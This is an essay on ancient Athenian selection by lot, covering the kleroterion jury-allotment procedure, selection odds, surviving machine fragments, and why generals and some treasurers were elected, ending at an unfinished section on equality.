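The farmer dropped his ticket into the gamma chest. An attendant shook all the chests, and the archon drew one ticket from each. Each man drawn became the ticket-hanger for his section and put the other men's tickets into the column of slots marked with the section's letter. Aristotle says the Athenians chose him by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might tamper with the results. He got an automatic place on a jury, so he had no reason to cheat on his own behalf. According to the Center for Hellenic Studies, the tickets went into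 the slots with the letter showing and the name hidden, which would have made it harder for bystanders to follow any one man's ticket.

Each machine had five columns, one for each of five sections, so each row held the tickets of five men from different sections. The archon put in black and white cubes, with one white cube for every five jurors he needed from the machine. The cubes lined up in a tube at the side, and he let them out one at a time, one for each row. IRAA, the French institute for research on ancient architecture, reconstructs the draw as starting with the top row. If the cube was white, all five men in the row had a place, and a crier called their names. If it was black, the ticket-hangers gave them back their tickets and they could go home, unpaid. The archon controlled how many white cubes went in, but he did that in front of everyone, and he had no say in who served.

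A juror whose row got a white cube then drew a counter from a jar to find out which court he would sit in. He held it up with the letter showing, and the archon dropped his ticket into the chest for the court with that letter. Aristotle says this draw prevented jurors from choosing their own court and prevented anyone else from collecting the jurors he wanted in one place. Because each man drew his own counter, it could also send the five men in a row to different courts.

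He showed the counter again at a barrier, where an attendant gave him a staff in the colour of his court. Each court had its colour painted on the lintel over the door. If he tried to enter a different court, perhaps to judge a friend's case, his staff would be the wrong colour. His ticket had been sent to the right court in a chest, and only the officials there could return it and pay him.

The presiding magistrates did not know where they would sit either. When the courts were full, two junior archons, themselves chosen by lot, each filled a box, one with a cube in the colour of each court and the other with a cube bearing the name of each magistrate. The first magistrate drawn went to the first court drawn, and so on. This was probably the most effective safeguard, because it came last. Each magistrate brought his own cases with him, so a litigant who had packed one of the three courts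 with friends had only a one-in-three chance of having his case heard there.

Inside the courtroom, the magistrate drew one ticket at random from each tribe's chest and then drew five of those ten. One of the five men ran the water-clock that timed the speeches, and the other four handled the votes. Nobody could have bribed them beforehand, because nobody knew who they would be. The remaining five learned the order and place in which each tribe would collect its pay, an arrangement Aristotle explains as crowd control. Jurors handed in their staffs when they voted and received a bronze voucher marked with a three, which they later exchanged for three obols. Jurors who did not vote got no voucher and were not paid.

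Boegehold (1960), in *Aristotle's Athenaion Politeia 65,2*, counted eight kinds of draw in Aristotle's account, including one for the man who handed out tokens at the door and one for the man who handed out pay vouchers. Boegehold counted the assignment of jurors to courts as one kind, though it took separate draws for the ticket-hangers, the cubes and the counters.

Aristotle does not explain what the token at the door was for. Earlier scholars connected it with pay, but Boegehold objected that jurors already had a voucher for that, and that nothing else in the procedure was so wasteful. Boegehold linked the token to a type of bronze piece that carries a single letter. Excavators found eight of these around the remains of a fourth-century court building in the Agora, the main square of Athens, including one inside a ballot box. A set had twenty-five different letters, and a jury made up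 of whole hundreds divides evenly by twenty-five. The letters may therefore have assigned jurors to sections of the benches, which would have separated friends a final time.

### What chance a man had

A man's chance of serving depended on how many men had turned up in his section. Three courts of 500 needed 1,500 jurors, or 150 from each tribe and 75 from each of the tribe's two machines. Each white cube selected a row of five men, so each machine needed 15. If forty men came from each of the five sections, they filled forty rows, and the archon added 25 black cubes to the 15 white ones. Every row was equally likely to get a white cube, so each man had a 15 in 40 chance, or 37.5 per cent.

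Ticket-hangers complicate this slightly. They served automatically and counted towards the total, so five of the machine's 75 places had gone before the first cube fell. If their own tickets stayed out of the slots, 39 rows remained, and the archon needed only 14 white cubes. The farmer had a 1/40 chance of becoming his section's ticket-hanger and a 39/40 chance of going into the machine, where 14 rows out of 39 won:

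1/40 + (39/40 × 14/39) = 15/40 = 37.5 per cent

His overall chance was exactly the same. A man who had just missed being ticket-hanger, however, had only 14/39, or about 36 per cent.

Men whose tickets were in the same row were chosen or rejected together. If the farmer and a friend from another section were in the same row, the chance that both got places was 37.5 per cent (again leaving the ticket-hangers aside). If they were in different rows, it was 13.5 per cent. With three courts sitting, two friends who both got places had about one chance in three of drawing counters for the same court. Friends in different rows would therefore have judged a case together on about one attempt in twenty-three. Friends from the same section were always in different rows, because their tickets were in the same column.

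Suppose that the sections were uneven, with only thirty men from the gamma section and forty from each of the others. The first thirty rows were complete, but the last ten had a gap. Aristotle does not explain what the archon did about this. If he drew only complete rows, he used 15 white cubes and 15 black ones, and each man in the gamma section had a 50 per cent chance. A man in another section had a three in four chance of being in a complete row and then a one in two chance of getting a white cube, which again makes 37.5 per cent. Once the tickets were hung, the ten men at the bottom of each long column had no chance. A dishonest ticket-hanger could have helped his friends by putting their tickets near the top.

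If the archon included the incomplete rows in the draw, everyone had the same 37.5 per cent chance, but the machine would on average have produced almost four jurors too few, and he would have had to find replacements. A single draw could not give the Athenians both equal chances and exact numbers.

If only complete rows counted, the number of columns makes no difference to anyone's chances. On a day with three courts, each section supplied fifteen jurors however many of its members turned up:

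| Men who came from the section | Chance of serving |
|---|---|
| 15 | 100 per cent |
| 20 | 75 per cent |
| 30 | 50 per cent |
| 40 | 37.5 per cent |
| 60 (the whole section, if the panel was evenly divided) | 25 per cent |

The same applied to whole tribes. In *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov*, the statistician Sharon Lohr describes the Athenian jury as a stratified random sample: the city divided the men into groups, then drew a set number from each. In Lohr's example, 400 men come from one tribe and 200 from each of the others. With 150 places per tribe, men from the crowded tribe would have a 37.5 per cent chance of selection and everyone else 75 per cent, although each juror's vote counted the same. The draw guaranteed the tribes equal numbers on every jury, but it gave individual men equal chances only if the tribes turned up in equal numbers and the attendants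 shook the chests properly.

The city needed more volunteers than it had places because each of the hundred sections had to provide an equal share of the jurors. O'Connell cites an estimate that filling 1,500 places, fifteen from each section, would have taken about 2,650 volunteers, and filling 500 would have taken about 1,450. With 2,650 volunteers, a section would have 26 or 27 on average, but the number would vary. Assuming each section had sixty members who decided independently whether to come, at least one section would still fall short of fifteen on roughly one day in fifteen.

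On these figures the farmer had about a 57 per cent chance of serving on a day with three courts, which gave him expected earnings of 1.7 obols. On a day with one court his chance was 34 per cent and his expected earnings were about one obol. He had to walk some hours each way. Under the old system he could have improved his odds by leaving home earlier.

### The stones

Modern scholars had Aristotle's text for more than forty years before they knew what a kleroterion was. Frederic Kenyon, whose English translation is still in wide use, thought it was a room for drawing lots. His version therefore has twenty "rooms", each with five "bars", where Aristotle describes twenty machines with five columns each. As late as 1927 the German scholar Hildebrecht Hommel argued that the kleroterion was an urn.

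Since the late nineteenth century, excavators had been finding fragments of the machines, small marble slabs with a frame like the front of a temple and rows of slots, without recognising them. The American scholar Sterling Dow identified them in 1937. IRAA credits two clues, Aristotle's description and an inscription that contains the word kleroterion. The inscription dates from 164/3 BC, when, according to Papazarkadas in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, the Athenians reused two old machines by inscribing decrees on the back. The partly restored text orders the secretary to write the decrees on a "stone kleroterion". The word "stone" suggests that some machines were made of something else, perhaps wood, which would help explain why so few early ones survive.

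Most of the surviving machines date from the Hellenistic period, the three centuries after Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, and so are later than the procedure Aristotle describes. Dow, in a passage Boegehold quotes, called them "descendants, rather than copies" of Aristotle's machines. Only one has a firm date, 162/1 BC. Four others carry the name of Habron, a treasurer in charge of the fees that litigants deposited before a trial. One of those four was found in 2003, during the excavation of an old building in the Plaka district.

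The date of Habron's machines is disputed. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Dedication of an allotment machine (kleroterion)* dates one of them to about 180 BC, in agreement with Stephen Tracy, a leading expert on the handwriting of Athenian stonecutters. Papazarkadas prefers the 160s, because Habron was still active in 156/5, the reuse of the two old machines suggests that the city was replacing its equipment in 164/3, and Athens had recovered the trading island of Delos in 167, which brought both money and lawsuits. The lettering fits either date, since the stonecutter whose style it resembles worked from 194/3 to 148/7. Papazarkadas's case is circumstantial, but it explains why one machine of known date and two discarded ones fall within three years of each other.

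The later machines vary considerably. One of the two that the Athenians reused in 164/3 had 300 slots in six columns. It probably belonged to a pair from a time when Athens had twelve tribes instead of ten, since two such machines would have had twelve columns of fifty slots, enough for an entire Council. Athenian Agora Excavations' *Fragment of an allotment machine (kleroterion)* identifies another as probably for choosing committees from all the tribes except the one in charge. Athenian Agora Excavations' *Kleroterion Fragments* describes a third fragment with fifteen slots in each line. These stones are good evidence for how a kleroterion worked in general, but the arrangement of two machines per tribe with five columns each comes from Aristotle alone. Dow based his well-known drawing on a stone from the Agora, as Athenian Agora Excavations' *Reconstruction of allotment machines based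 on actual kleroterion I 3967* notes, and fitted it to Aristotle's description.

No complete machine has been found, and the part that did the drawing is lost. According to *Kleroterion* (2023), a report on a digital reconstruction, marks on the stone suggest that the tube was probably bronze, but no tube survives. Nor does anything that shows how the archon released the cubes one at a time, and Dow and J. D. Bishop proposed different solutions. In *The Cleroterium* (1970), Bishop admired Dow's work but was uneasy about some small mechanical details. He thought the tube was removable, which would rule out Dow's drawing of a tube and funnel in one piece. Scholars also disagree about whether the machines used cubes or balls. Boegehold held that Aristotle's machines used cubes and the second-century ones small balls, while *Kleroterion* considers balls more likely in both.

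A riddle by the comic poet Euboulos, written around 370, may describe the missing part. It tells of an upright statue with its mouth open at the bottom and a hole drilled through it from head to foot. The statue gives birth to men one at a time from its behind, and some of them get a living while others wander off. Carawan thinks the riddle describes the allotment machine. If so, the machines had a channel running from top to bottom forty years before Aristotle wrote, and they gave results one at a time.

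French researchers have tried to fill the gap by experiment. According to IRAA, they started with cardboard models, moved on to a replica carved by a robot, and then had a sculptor make one with ancient techniques in Pentelic marble, the stone of the Parthenon. They planned a trial draw in the Agora for 4 October 2024, with 150 people competing for 25 places, which meant five white cubes for thirty rows and a one in six chance of selection. Equality by Lot's *The French School of Athens builds a kleroterion* (2025) reports that a film crew recorded the draw for a documentary. In the re-enactment that Lohr saw on American television in 2026, each column of the machine belonged to a tribe, whereas the juror machines Aristotle describes had a column for each section of a single tribe.

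### Why so complicated?

Aristotle does not explain how a man got his section letter. Dow assumed that officials gave the letters out at random. Carawan suggests that they assigned them by region, on the model of Cleisthenes' tribes. Each tribe's city, coastal and inland demes would have had their own letters, spread out so that any row of five tickets included men from all three regions. The best evidence for this is a speech of 348 in which Mantitheos worries about a half-brother with the same name. The two belonged to the same middle-sized deme, and Mantitheos takes it for granted that their tickets would be identical.

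The speech concerns tickets for public office, not for the courts, but Carawan thinks that officials assigned the letters for both in the same way. If so, big demes must have had several letters. Acharnae held 22 of its tribe's fifty Council seats, so a single letter for the whole deme would have put about two-fifths of the tribe in one section, but Aristotle describes the sections as roughly equal. The bronze tickets show both the deme and the letter, so they offer a possible test of Carawan's theory. If he is right, tickets of the same period from a small deme should all have the same letter.

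Dow wondered why, if the Athenians decided five men's fates with one cube to save time, they did not use ten columns and decide ten at once. Carawan's theory does not answer this, since a row of ten would also have included all three regions. Using ten columns would probably have saved little time. On our imaginary day, a single ten-column machine would have needed forty cubes for each tribe instead of eighty, but a crier would still have had to call 150 names, and 150 men would still have had to come forward, draw a counter and show it to the archon. Two narrower machines may simply have been easier to build and read.

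The number of draws seems excessive, since once the counters had scattered the jurors at random, drawing letters for the courts added nothing to the randomness. In "Just Rituals" (2000), Victor Bers addressed why the fourth-century courts went through what his subtitle calls a "rigmarole", and Carawan cites the article for the point that symbolism mattered. A public draw with coloured staffs and a crier certainly made a good show, and it let every litigant see that nobody had picked his judges.

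The Athenians also had practical reasons, and Aristotle gives one for nearly every step he explains. They had seen jurors collect extra letters and pass on their tickets, and they changed the system at least twice in a century. Several of the draws protected against the failure of another. If an archon let a friend pick his own counter, for instance, the draw for magistrates still kept the friend from knowing whose case he would hear. Procedures tend to develop this kind of overlap when people add a new precaution each time somebody gets round the old ones.

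The draw need not have taken very long, since the ten tribes could hold theirs at the same time. If each man needed ten seconds to answer to his name, draw a counter and show it, a tribe could have chosen its 150 jurors in 25 minutes, not counting the time to load the machines. That is only a guess, and IRAA lists the length of the sessions and the space they occupied among the things historians still do not know.

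## Expertise: why generals and some financial officers were elected

The Athenians elected their generals by show of hands in the Assembly instead of choosing them by lot. They held the election as soon as the omens were good after the sixth of the year's ten divisions had ended, which meant February at the earliest. The Council discussed the election beforehand, as it did all Assembly business. The ten generals commanded the army and the fleet, and they could be re-elected every year without limit.

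Generals were the best-known exception to the lot, but there were others. Aristotle says the Athenians filled every post of routine administration by lot except three: the military treasurer, the superintendent of springs, and the commissioners of the theoric fund, which paid for citizens to attend festivals. He adds that the people also elected every military officer, and he later mentions other elected posts.

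### The elected posts

| Post | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | 10 | Commanded the army and the fleet |
| Taxiarchs | 10, one per tribe | Led their tribe's infantry and appointed its captains |
| Cavalry commanders | 2, and 1 for the island of Lemnos | Led the cavalry, five tribes each |
| Tribal cavalry officers | 10, one per tribe | Led their tribe's horsemen |
| Treasurers of the *Paralus* and the *Ammonias* | 2 | Handled the money of two state ships |
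| Enrolment commissioners | 10 | Drew up the cavalry roll |
| Guardians and director of the young men in training | 10 and 1 | Supervised their military service |
| Trainers | 2, with instructors under them | Taught fighting in armour, archery, javelin and catapult |
| Military treasurer | 1 | Ran the war fund |
| Theoric commissioners | Not stated | Ran the festival fund |
| Superintendent of springs | 1 | Looked after the water supply |
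| Master shipbuilders | Not stated | Built the warships |
| Reading clerk | 1 | Read documents aloud to the Assembly and the Council |
| Superintendents of the Mysteries | 4 | Helped the King to run the rites of Demeter at Eleusis |

Aristotle's figures for elected officials add up to 65, about one in twenty of the 1,200 posts that Hansen counted. Taylor, in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, also counts envoys among the elected, but their number depended on how many missions the city sent out.

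Some of these elections limited who could be chosen. Under oath, the fathers in each tribe nominated three men over forty for guardian of the young men, and the Assembly then elected one of the three. Two of the four superintendents of the Mysteries had to come from the Eumolpidae and the Ceryces, the families that supplied the priests.

### Who looked after the money

In the 330s Athens elected its military treasurer and theoric commissioners, but not most of the people who handled public money. Modern accounts often say that it elected its financial officers along with its generals. Demont counts the most important financial posts among the elected ones, which is fair for the 330s if the treasurer and commissioners held the most important posts.

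The city chose the ten treasurers of Athena by lot, one from each tribe. It borrowed from its temple treasuries to fight the Peloponnesian War of 431 to 404, so men chosen by lot looked after part of the money for the war. It also used the lot to choose the ten commissioners who leased out the silver mines and the right to collect taxes, the ten receivers who took in the revenue, and the auditors.

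According to Rhodes, the Council was responsible for the city's finances until about the middle of the fourth century, when control passed to a few powerful elected treasurers. Rhodes suggests that they became powerful because, like the Council before them, they knew how all the boards worked, while each of the old boards saw only its own part of the business.

The allotted boards continued to work alongside the elected financial officers. When the city leased its mines, the elected military treasurer and theoric commissioners sat with the ten allotted commissioners, and the Council voted on who got the leases. The allotted boards disappear from the record only in the Hellenistic period.

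Historians dispute whether the fifth-century hellenotamiai, or treasurers of the Greeks, who received the tribute from Athens's allies, were elected. Because the sums were so large, historians have often supposed that the Assembly elected them, but there is no direct evidence for it. Rhodes's *The Organization of Athenian Public Finance* (2013) notes an inscription of 410/9 with two hellenotamiai from each tribe. This is consistent with either election or lot, since the generals, who were elected, had also once come one from each tribe.

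Aristotle also quotes a constitution that the oligarchs drafted in 411, under which the hellenotamiai would have been elected. The same draft would have made the archons and the treasurers of Athena elective, though the democracy chose both by lot. The draft therefore shows what the oligarchs wanted, but it is weak evidence of earlier Athenian practice. The hellenotamiai may well have been elected, but their case is too uncertain to support the claim that Athens always elected its financial officers.

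### The argument from skill

The nearest thing to an ancient explanation comes from Aristotle, in *Politics*, where he lists the characteristic features of democracy. One is appointment by lot to all offices, "or to all but those which require experience and skill". Another is that nobody should hold the same office twice, or not often, with an exception for military posts. Aristotle is describing what democrats do, and he does not argue for it himself. As an argument it would need four premises:

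1. Every citizen should have a turn in office unless there is a good reason against it.
2. Some posts need experience and skill that most citizens lack.
3. Voters can tell which candidates have them.
4. The other posts need nothing that an ordinary citizen lacks.

Aristotle says democrats hold the first of these because they think freedom means ruling and being ruled in turn. The other three are factual claims. If voters cannot recognise skill, for example, electing officials gives up the equal chance of office that the lot provides and gains nothing in return.

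The claim that some posts need skill is easiest to defend for generals, because they had so much freedom of action. Morassi (2022), in *War Mandates in the Peloponnesian War*, compares the Assembly's orders to generals with what the generals then did. The Assembly decided on the expedition, its commanders, its resources and its aims. Debra Hamel had earlier collected many such orders to show how tightly the Assembly controlled its generals, but Morassi finds that only six of them, less than a quarter, contained detailed instructions for conducting the campaign.

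In 415 the Assembly sent three generals to Sicily, and when they got there they still had to settle on a strategy. Nicias wanted to help Athens' ally Egesta, make a show of force against Syracuse and leave it at that. Alcibiades wanted to build alliances first, while Lamachus wanted to attack Syracuse at once, before it was ready. Three years later another general, Phrynichus, refused to fight a Spartan fleet until he knew how many ships it had, although his colleagues wanted a battle. The Assembly was days away by sea and could not have corrected a mistake in time, so it mattered a great deal who held the command.

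The history of the polemarch, the archon who originally led the army, also supports the skill argument. According to Aristotle, the Athenians created the post because some of their kings had been weak in war. In 487 they began choosing all the archons, including the polemarch, by lot. Matteo Zaccarini, in a chapter of *Rediscovering Greek Institutions*, edited by Barbato, Canevaro and Esu (2025), finds that by the 480s the polemarch had already lost his authority to the elected generals. His remaining duties were sacrifices, funeral games and lawsuits involving foreigners.

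That order of events suggests that the Athenians were willing to choose the polemarch by lot because the generals already ran the wars. But Herodotus says that the polemarch at the battle of Marathon in 490, three years before the reform, was chosen by lot, so scholars have to reject one date or the other. Either way, the Athenians did not leave a man chosen by lot in command of an army for long.

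The Athenians also changed how they elected generals. At first each tribe had one, but by Aristotle's time the Assembly chose all ten from the citizens as a whole. Scholars have dated the change anywhere from the 460s to the 330s. It could have had a large effect on quality. Suppose that the ten best commanders in Athens were scattered at random among ten tribes of equal size. Each tribe would have had about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of ten) of having none of them. On average three or four tribes would have had none, so a board with one man from each tribe would have left out three or four of the best ten. The allotted boards, which were meant to share out the work, mostly kept their tribal seats, as did the taxiarchs, who commanded the men of their own tribe.

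### Could voters recognise a good general?

In *Memorabilia*, his recollections of Socrates, Xenophon describes a veteran named Nikomachides who comes home angry from the elections. He has commanded companies and regiments for years, and he uncovers his scars to prove it. The voters have passed him over for Antisthenes, who has never served in the infantry or distinguished himself in the cavalry and, according to Nikomachides, understands nothing except making money.

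Socrates defends the voters' choice. He says Antisthenes will be able to keep the men supplied and is eager to win. The choruses Antisthenes paid for at festivals always won because he found the best trainers, although he knew nothing about music himself. Socrates argues that a general needs the same abilities as the head of a business: he must get people to obey him willingly, put the right man in the right place, reward and punish, and make allies. When Nikomachides asks how business ability will help in battle, Socrates replies that it will help most there, because a good businessman knows that nothing brings as much gain as a victory or as much loss as a defeat, so he will not fight until he is ready.

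The conversation is a literary one, and nobody knows why the voters chose Antisthenes. They either could not recognise a soldier, if Nikomachides is right, or recognised a skill that soldiers tend to undervalue, if Socrates is. Either way, they did not require experience of war, which is one of the two things Aristotle's rule is supposed to protect. They may also have had a less flattering motive, since Socrates expects Antisthenes to spend his own money more readily on a war than he did on a chorus.

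Voters had little else to guide them. Taylor points out that in Rome a candidate for high office had to have held lower ones, but Athens had no such requirement. Scars impressed Roman voters, but Taylor suggests that in Athens they may have reminded people of Peisistratus, who had used his wounds on the way to becoming a tyrant. Alcibiades based his case for a command partly on his victories in the Olympic chariot race. Isocrates complained that the Athenians elected the most blatant bribers as generals, although the penalty for bribery was death. Almost nothing is known about how candidates won votes, and there is much less evidence of canvassing in Athens than in Rome.

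In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers the objection that only experts should elect experts or call them to account, just as only a doctor can judge whether a doctor has done well. He answers that the user of a thing is sometimes a better judge than its maker, as a householder judges a house better than its builder and a dinner guest judges the food better than the cook. This argument suits the election of generals quite well, because many of the voters had rowed or marched under the candidates. It suits a general's first election less well, as with Antisthenes, under whom nobody had yet served.

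Voters might misjudge a new general, but unlimited re-election partly made up for this. After a campaign or two, they could judge him by his results and either re-elect him or drop him. They could not do this with an office that a man could hold only once.

### Tasks that changed hands

Some of the posts that the Athenians filled by vote rather than by lot did require particular skills. The clearest example is the elected reading clerk, who Aristotle says had no duty except to read aloud. The job needed a good voice and fluent reading, which not everybody had and which the Assembly could judge by listening. Shipbuilding and drill were also teachable skills with visible results.

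Expertise explains some other elected posts less well. The Athenians once elected the Council's secretary, who kept the public records. Aristotle says that they chose the most distinguished and trustworthy men, and infers this from the secretaries' names on the stones that record treaties. That is weak evidence, since a name at the head of a decree might only serve to date it. In any case, he describes a reward for reputation and does not mention skill with documents. By the 320s the Athenians chose the secretary by lot. Rhodes shows that until the 360s the secretary was a councillor who served for a tenth of the year, and that after that he came from outside the Council and served a full year. The job had probably become more demanding, yet the Athenians stopped electing people to it.

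The superintendents of the Dionysia, the great theatre festival, are an even clearer case. The Assembly used to elect ten of them, and they paid for the procession themselves. Later the state contributed a hundred minas (10,000 drachmas) towards the costs, and the city chose one superintendent from each tribe by lot. The procession was presumably no easier to organise than before, but superintendents no longer needed to be rich, so the reason for electing them had gone.

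By the 330s, one elected official and one chosen by lot did nearly the same work. An elected general was in charge of the groups of rich men who paid for warships. He named the men who had to run a ship and dealt with their claims that somebody richer should do it instead. The archon, chosen by lot, named the rich men who had to pay for choruses at the festivals and dealt with the same kind of claim. The general's job does not seem to have needed any skill that the archon's did not. It was probably held by an elected official because the Athenians elected generals and then gave one of them an administrative job, rather than because warships mattered more than choruses. Zaccarini shows that from about the middle of the fourth century many generals did more administration than campaigning, and that later in Athens' history every general had a fixed posting, in some cases concerned with supplies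 or buildings.

### Danger, wealth and re-election

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fifth-century pamphlet wrongly attributed to Xenophon, gives a different explanation. Its author, whom scholars call the Old Oligarch, disliked democracy but thought the Athenians were good at preserving it. According to *The Old Oligarch* (2012), he wrote after 446 and probably before 424. He says that the safety of the whole people depends on how well certain offices are run. In his account, the people do not ask for a share by lot in the generalships or the cavalry commands, because they know they gain more by leaving these to the most powerful men. They are keen on the posts that bring pay and profit at home.

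Danger and skill are difficult to separate as reasons for electing officials, since a lack of skill matters most where mistakes do the most harm. But the Athenians elected the reading clerk, who needed skill but could not have endangered anybody, and they chose the dockyard guards by lot even though the city depended on the fleet. Skill explains these cases better than danger does. The Old Oligarch may still be right about the motives. He assumes that poor men could have demanded a share in the high commands and decided that it was not worth it, and nobody is known to have proposed drawing generals by lot.

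The Athenians may also have elected some officials because they wanted people with enough property to pay for their mistakes. Rhodes cites the orator Dinarchus as evidence that generals and public speakers were expected to own land in Attica and have legitimate children. In the constitution that Aristotle wrongly credits to Draco, a general needs property worth at least a hundred minas and a legitimate child over ten years old, while an archon needs only ten minas. Whoever wrote that passage assumed that a commander should have something to lose.

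The need to protect public money does not explain the elections, because the city could limit who was eligible and still use the lot. The treasurers of Athena, who were chosen by lot, had charge of more portable wealth than anyone else in the city. The law reduced the risk by restricting the draw to the richest class, and by the 320s the city no longer enforced even that.

Aristotle adds a political reason for electing officials. He praises a moderate democracy of farmers in which the people elect wealthy men to the highest offices and then hold them to account. He thinks upper-class citizens will accept this because they will not be ruled by their inferiors. He also recommends the practice of Tarentum, a Greek city in southern Italy, which filled some offices by lot so that the people could take part and others by vote so that the state would be better run. No Athenian is known to have defended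 elections as a concession to the rich, but the generalship did give ambitious men a reason to work within the democracy.

Continuity is a stronger explanation for the generals, because the Athenians had to vote if they wanted to keep a commander who was doing well. Demont notes that they elected Pericles fifteen times. Had they drawn lots instead, even with only one rival each year, his chance of winning fifteen draws in a row would have been one in 32,768.

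A city can also get continuity without elections by lengthening terms. The Athenians chose by lot the ten commissioners who ran the Panathenaea, the festival of Athena, taking one from each tribe and keeping them in office for four years. An allotted general with a four-year term would have had time to learn his job, but if he was bad at it, the city would have had to dismiss him. It could replace a bad elected general at the next election.

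Habit must also have played a part. Athens had elected its generals since about 500, before it began to draw its archons from a large pool, so nobody had to decide to make an exception for them. Zaccarini uses path dependence, the way past decisions narrow later ones, to explain why the office changed so little in form. One example is a decree of 271/0, when Athens had twelve tribes but still only ten taxiarchs, so two tribes had none. The Athenians may likewise have gone on electing officials whose work no longer required election. Habit cannot explain why the fourth-century treasurers were elected, though, because the Athenians created those posts when the lot was already the normal method.

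### Nobody draws lots for a pilot

Socrates and his followers thought that the Athenians had made too few exceptions. Xenophon reports that Socrates' accuser said he taught young men to despise the constitution by calling it foolish to appoint the city's rulers by lot, when nobody would choose a pilot, a builder or a flute-player that way, though their mistakes do much less harm. In his *Rhetoric*, a handbook of persuasion, Aristotle illustrates the Socratic kind of comparison with the argument that choosing officials by lot is like drawing lots for athletes instead of picking those fit to compete, or for a helmsman among the crew instead of picking the one who knows how to steer.

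The anonymous *Dissoi Logoi* is a set of contrasting arguments from about 400 BC, and Equality by Lot (2014) prints the passage on the lot in translation. The author asks a supporter of the lot why he does not use it to assign tasks to his household slaves, so that the driver might cook and the cook drive the team. He asks the same about smiths, cobblers and carpenters. He also argues that the lot is not democratic, since it might give power to men who hate the people. The scrutiny could catch such men, but not incompetent ones.

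In Plato's version of the pilot argument, in the *Republic*, the people are a shipowner who is bigger and stronger than everyone else on board but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors quarrel over the helm, although none of them has learned to navigate, and whoever persuades or drugs the owner wins it. They dismiss the true navigator as a stargazer. Plato doesn't mention the lot here, and his attack applies to elections as much as to the lot. Xenophon's Socrates also treats the two methods alike. In a passage that Demont quotes, he says that a real ruler is one who knows how to rule, and that neither the votes of ordinary people nor a lot can make someone a ruler. Anyone who uses the pilot argument to defend the Athenian mixture of vote and lot therefore has to disagree with Socrates about elections.

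Hansen replied, as Demont reports, that the Athenians drew their magistrates by lot precisely so that the ship of state would have no captain. This is a good reply for most magistrates, because they did not set policy. The Assembly did, and the men who influenced it most were its regular speakers, who needed no office. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates himself observes that the Athenians send for builders to advise them on buildings and shipwrights to advise them on ships, but let anybody advise them on how to run the city. They evidently believed that every citizen knew something about politics.

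Magistrates usually had narrow duties and did much of their work in public. When payments to the state fell due, for example, a public slave who guarded the records took out the relevant list, and the ten receivers crossed off each payment in front of the Council as it came in. They then gave the list back and shared out the money among the magistrates. The next day they brought in their allocation on a wooden board, read it aloud, and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing. A receiver had to be honest and able to read and count. He did not have to decide how to punish people who failed to pay, because the law already laid down that they owed double or went to prison.

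Working in boards of ten also made it more likely that someone had the necessary skill. If only one citizen in five could keep accounts, a board of ten had an 89 per cent chance of including at least one who could (one minus 0.8 to the power of ten), compared with 20 per cent for a single official. This helped only if the other members listened to the man who understood the figures, and it did not help with jobs that one person had to do alone.

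An official who did work alone could sometimes choose his own assistants. The Archon, the King and the polemarch each named two assessors, who had to pass their own scrutiny and audit. An archon chosen by lot who lacked expertise could therefore find someone who had it, as Antisthenes did with his choruses. The clerks and slaves who stayed on as officials changed must also have known a good deal, though little evidence survives of how much the officials relied on them.

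The Socratic objection is much stronger against the Council. It prepared the Assembly's agenda and for about a century ran the city's finances, which is something like steering a ship. Its members had a year to learn how the finances worked, and in a typical year at least half of them had never served before. Aristotle's point that a crowd may judge well together is some defence, but it doesn't explain how a new Council could know what earlier ones had learned. The Athenians seem to have noticed the difficulty. In the middle of the fourth century they put elected treasurers in charge of finance, for reasons that Rhodes connects with knowledge, and they had by then replaced the Council's short-term secretaries with one who served all year. By electing treasurers they in effect accepted part of Socrates' argument, though neither change went as far as he would have liked.

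### Keeping control of the generals

The Athenians elected their generals for skill but continued to judge them, and they chose many of the judges by lot. The six junior archons, also chosen by lot, brought the generals' accounts before a court. In the fourth century the people also voted regularly on the conduct of officials, including generals, so a general who served for ten years faced a hundred of these votes. Morassi points out that there is no similar evidence for the fifth century, when the empire was at its height, though the generals did report regularly to the Assembly.

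The Assembly could remove generals from office. In 415 it recalled Alcibiades from Sicily to stand trial for mocking the Mysteries at a private party, a charge unrelated to his conduct of the war. Morassi treats this as the only known recall of the century, but the Assembly also dismissed Phrynichus in the winter of 412/11, after a political opponent accused him of betraying an ally. In 406 it dismissed almost the whole board of generals.

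In that year eight generals defeated a Spartan fleet off the Arginusae islands, near Lesbos, but lost twenty-five ships. A storm stopped them from picking up the crews, and many men drowned. The Assembly removed all eight from office. Two stayed away, and six came home to defend themselves. After an angry debate, the Assembly decided to judge all eight with a single vote, without separate hearings. Socrates was on the Council that year, and his tribe was presiding. He objected that the procedure was illegal and did not give way when his colleagues did. The Assembly condemned all eight, and the city executed the six who had come home. The Athenians soon regretted it and turned on the men who had misled them. Aristotle exaggerates when he says that the vote condemned all ten of the year's generals, including some who had not been in the battle.

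Arginusae was exceptional in its scale, but trials of generals were common. Hansen, who catalogued the known impeachments, estimated that about a fifth of all generals faced one at some point in their careers. The risk in any one year was lower, and the estimate relies on incomplete records, in which famous men and scandals are more likely to survive. Even so, few elected officials anywhere have run such a risk. The jurors who decided most of these cases had no more military training than other citizens.

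The threat of trial probably deterred some corruption, but it also affected decisions in the field. In 413 the Athenians besieging Syracuse lost a night battle on the heights above the city. Two of the generals, Eurymedon and Demosthenes (not the later orator), wanted to withdraw. Nicias refused because he expected the Athenians at home to disapprove and prosecute the generals when they returned. Morassi argues that Nicias had the authority to withdraw, as Phrynichus did when he avoided a battle the following year, and that only fear of the voters held him back. The army stayed until it was too late to escape, and the Syracusans destroyed it and executed Nicias.

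## What kind of equality the lot gave

The Athenians elected commanders like Nicias and chose nearly all other officials by lot. Both friends and enemies of the democracy considered the lot more equal than election, but they did not all mean the same thing by equality. The ancient sources, and the modern books based on them, fail to distinguish at least four ideas of equality, and a city can have any one of these without the others.

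Our farmer from Acharnae has an equal chance if his ticket is as likely to come up as any other in the draw. He has an equal share over time if offices change hands often enough that he holds about as many in his life as his neighbours do. He has equal worth for an office if his fellow citizens think he would do the job as well as any other candidate. The Council resembles the people if farmers, poor men and men from distant villages hold seats roughly in proportion to their numbers. This can be true even if our farmer never serves.

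A rota that gave each man a turn in order of age would share office equally without chance. Two brothers who drew lots for a throne would have equal chances, but the winner would be king for life. An official who picked 500 councillors by hand could make them resemble the citizens more closely than a lottery would.

### What ancient writers had in mind

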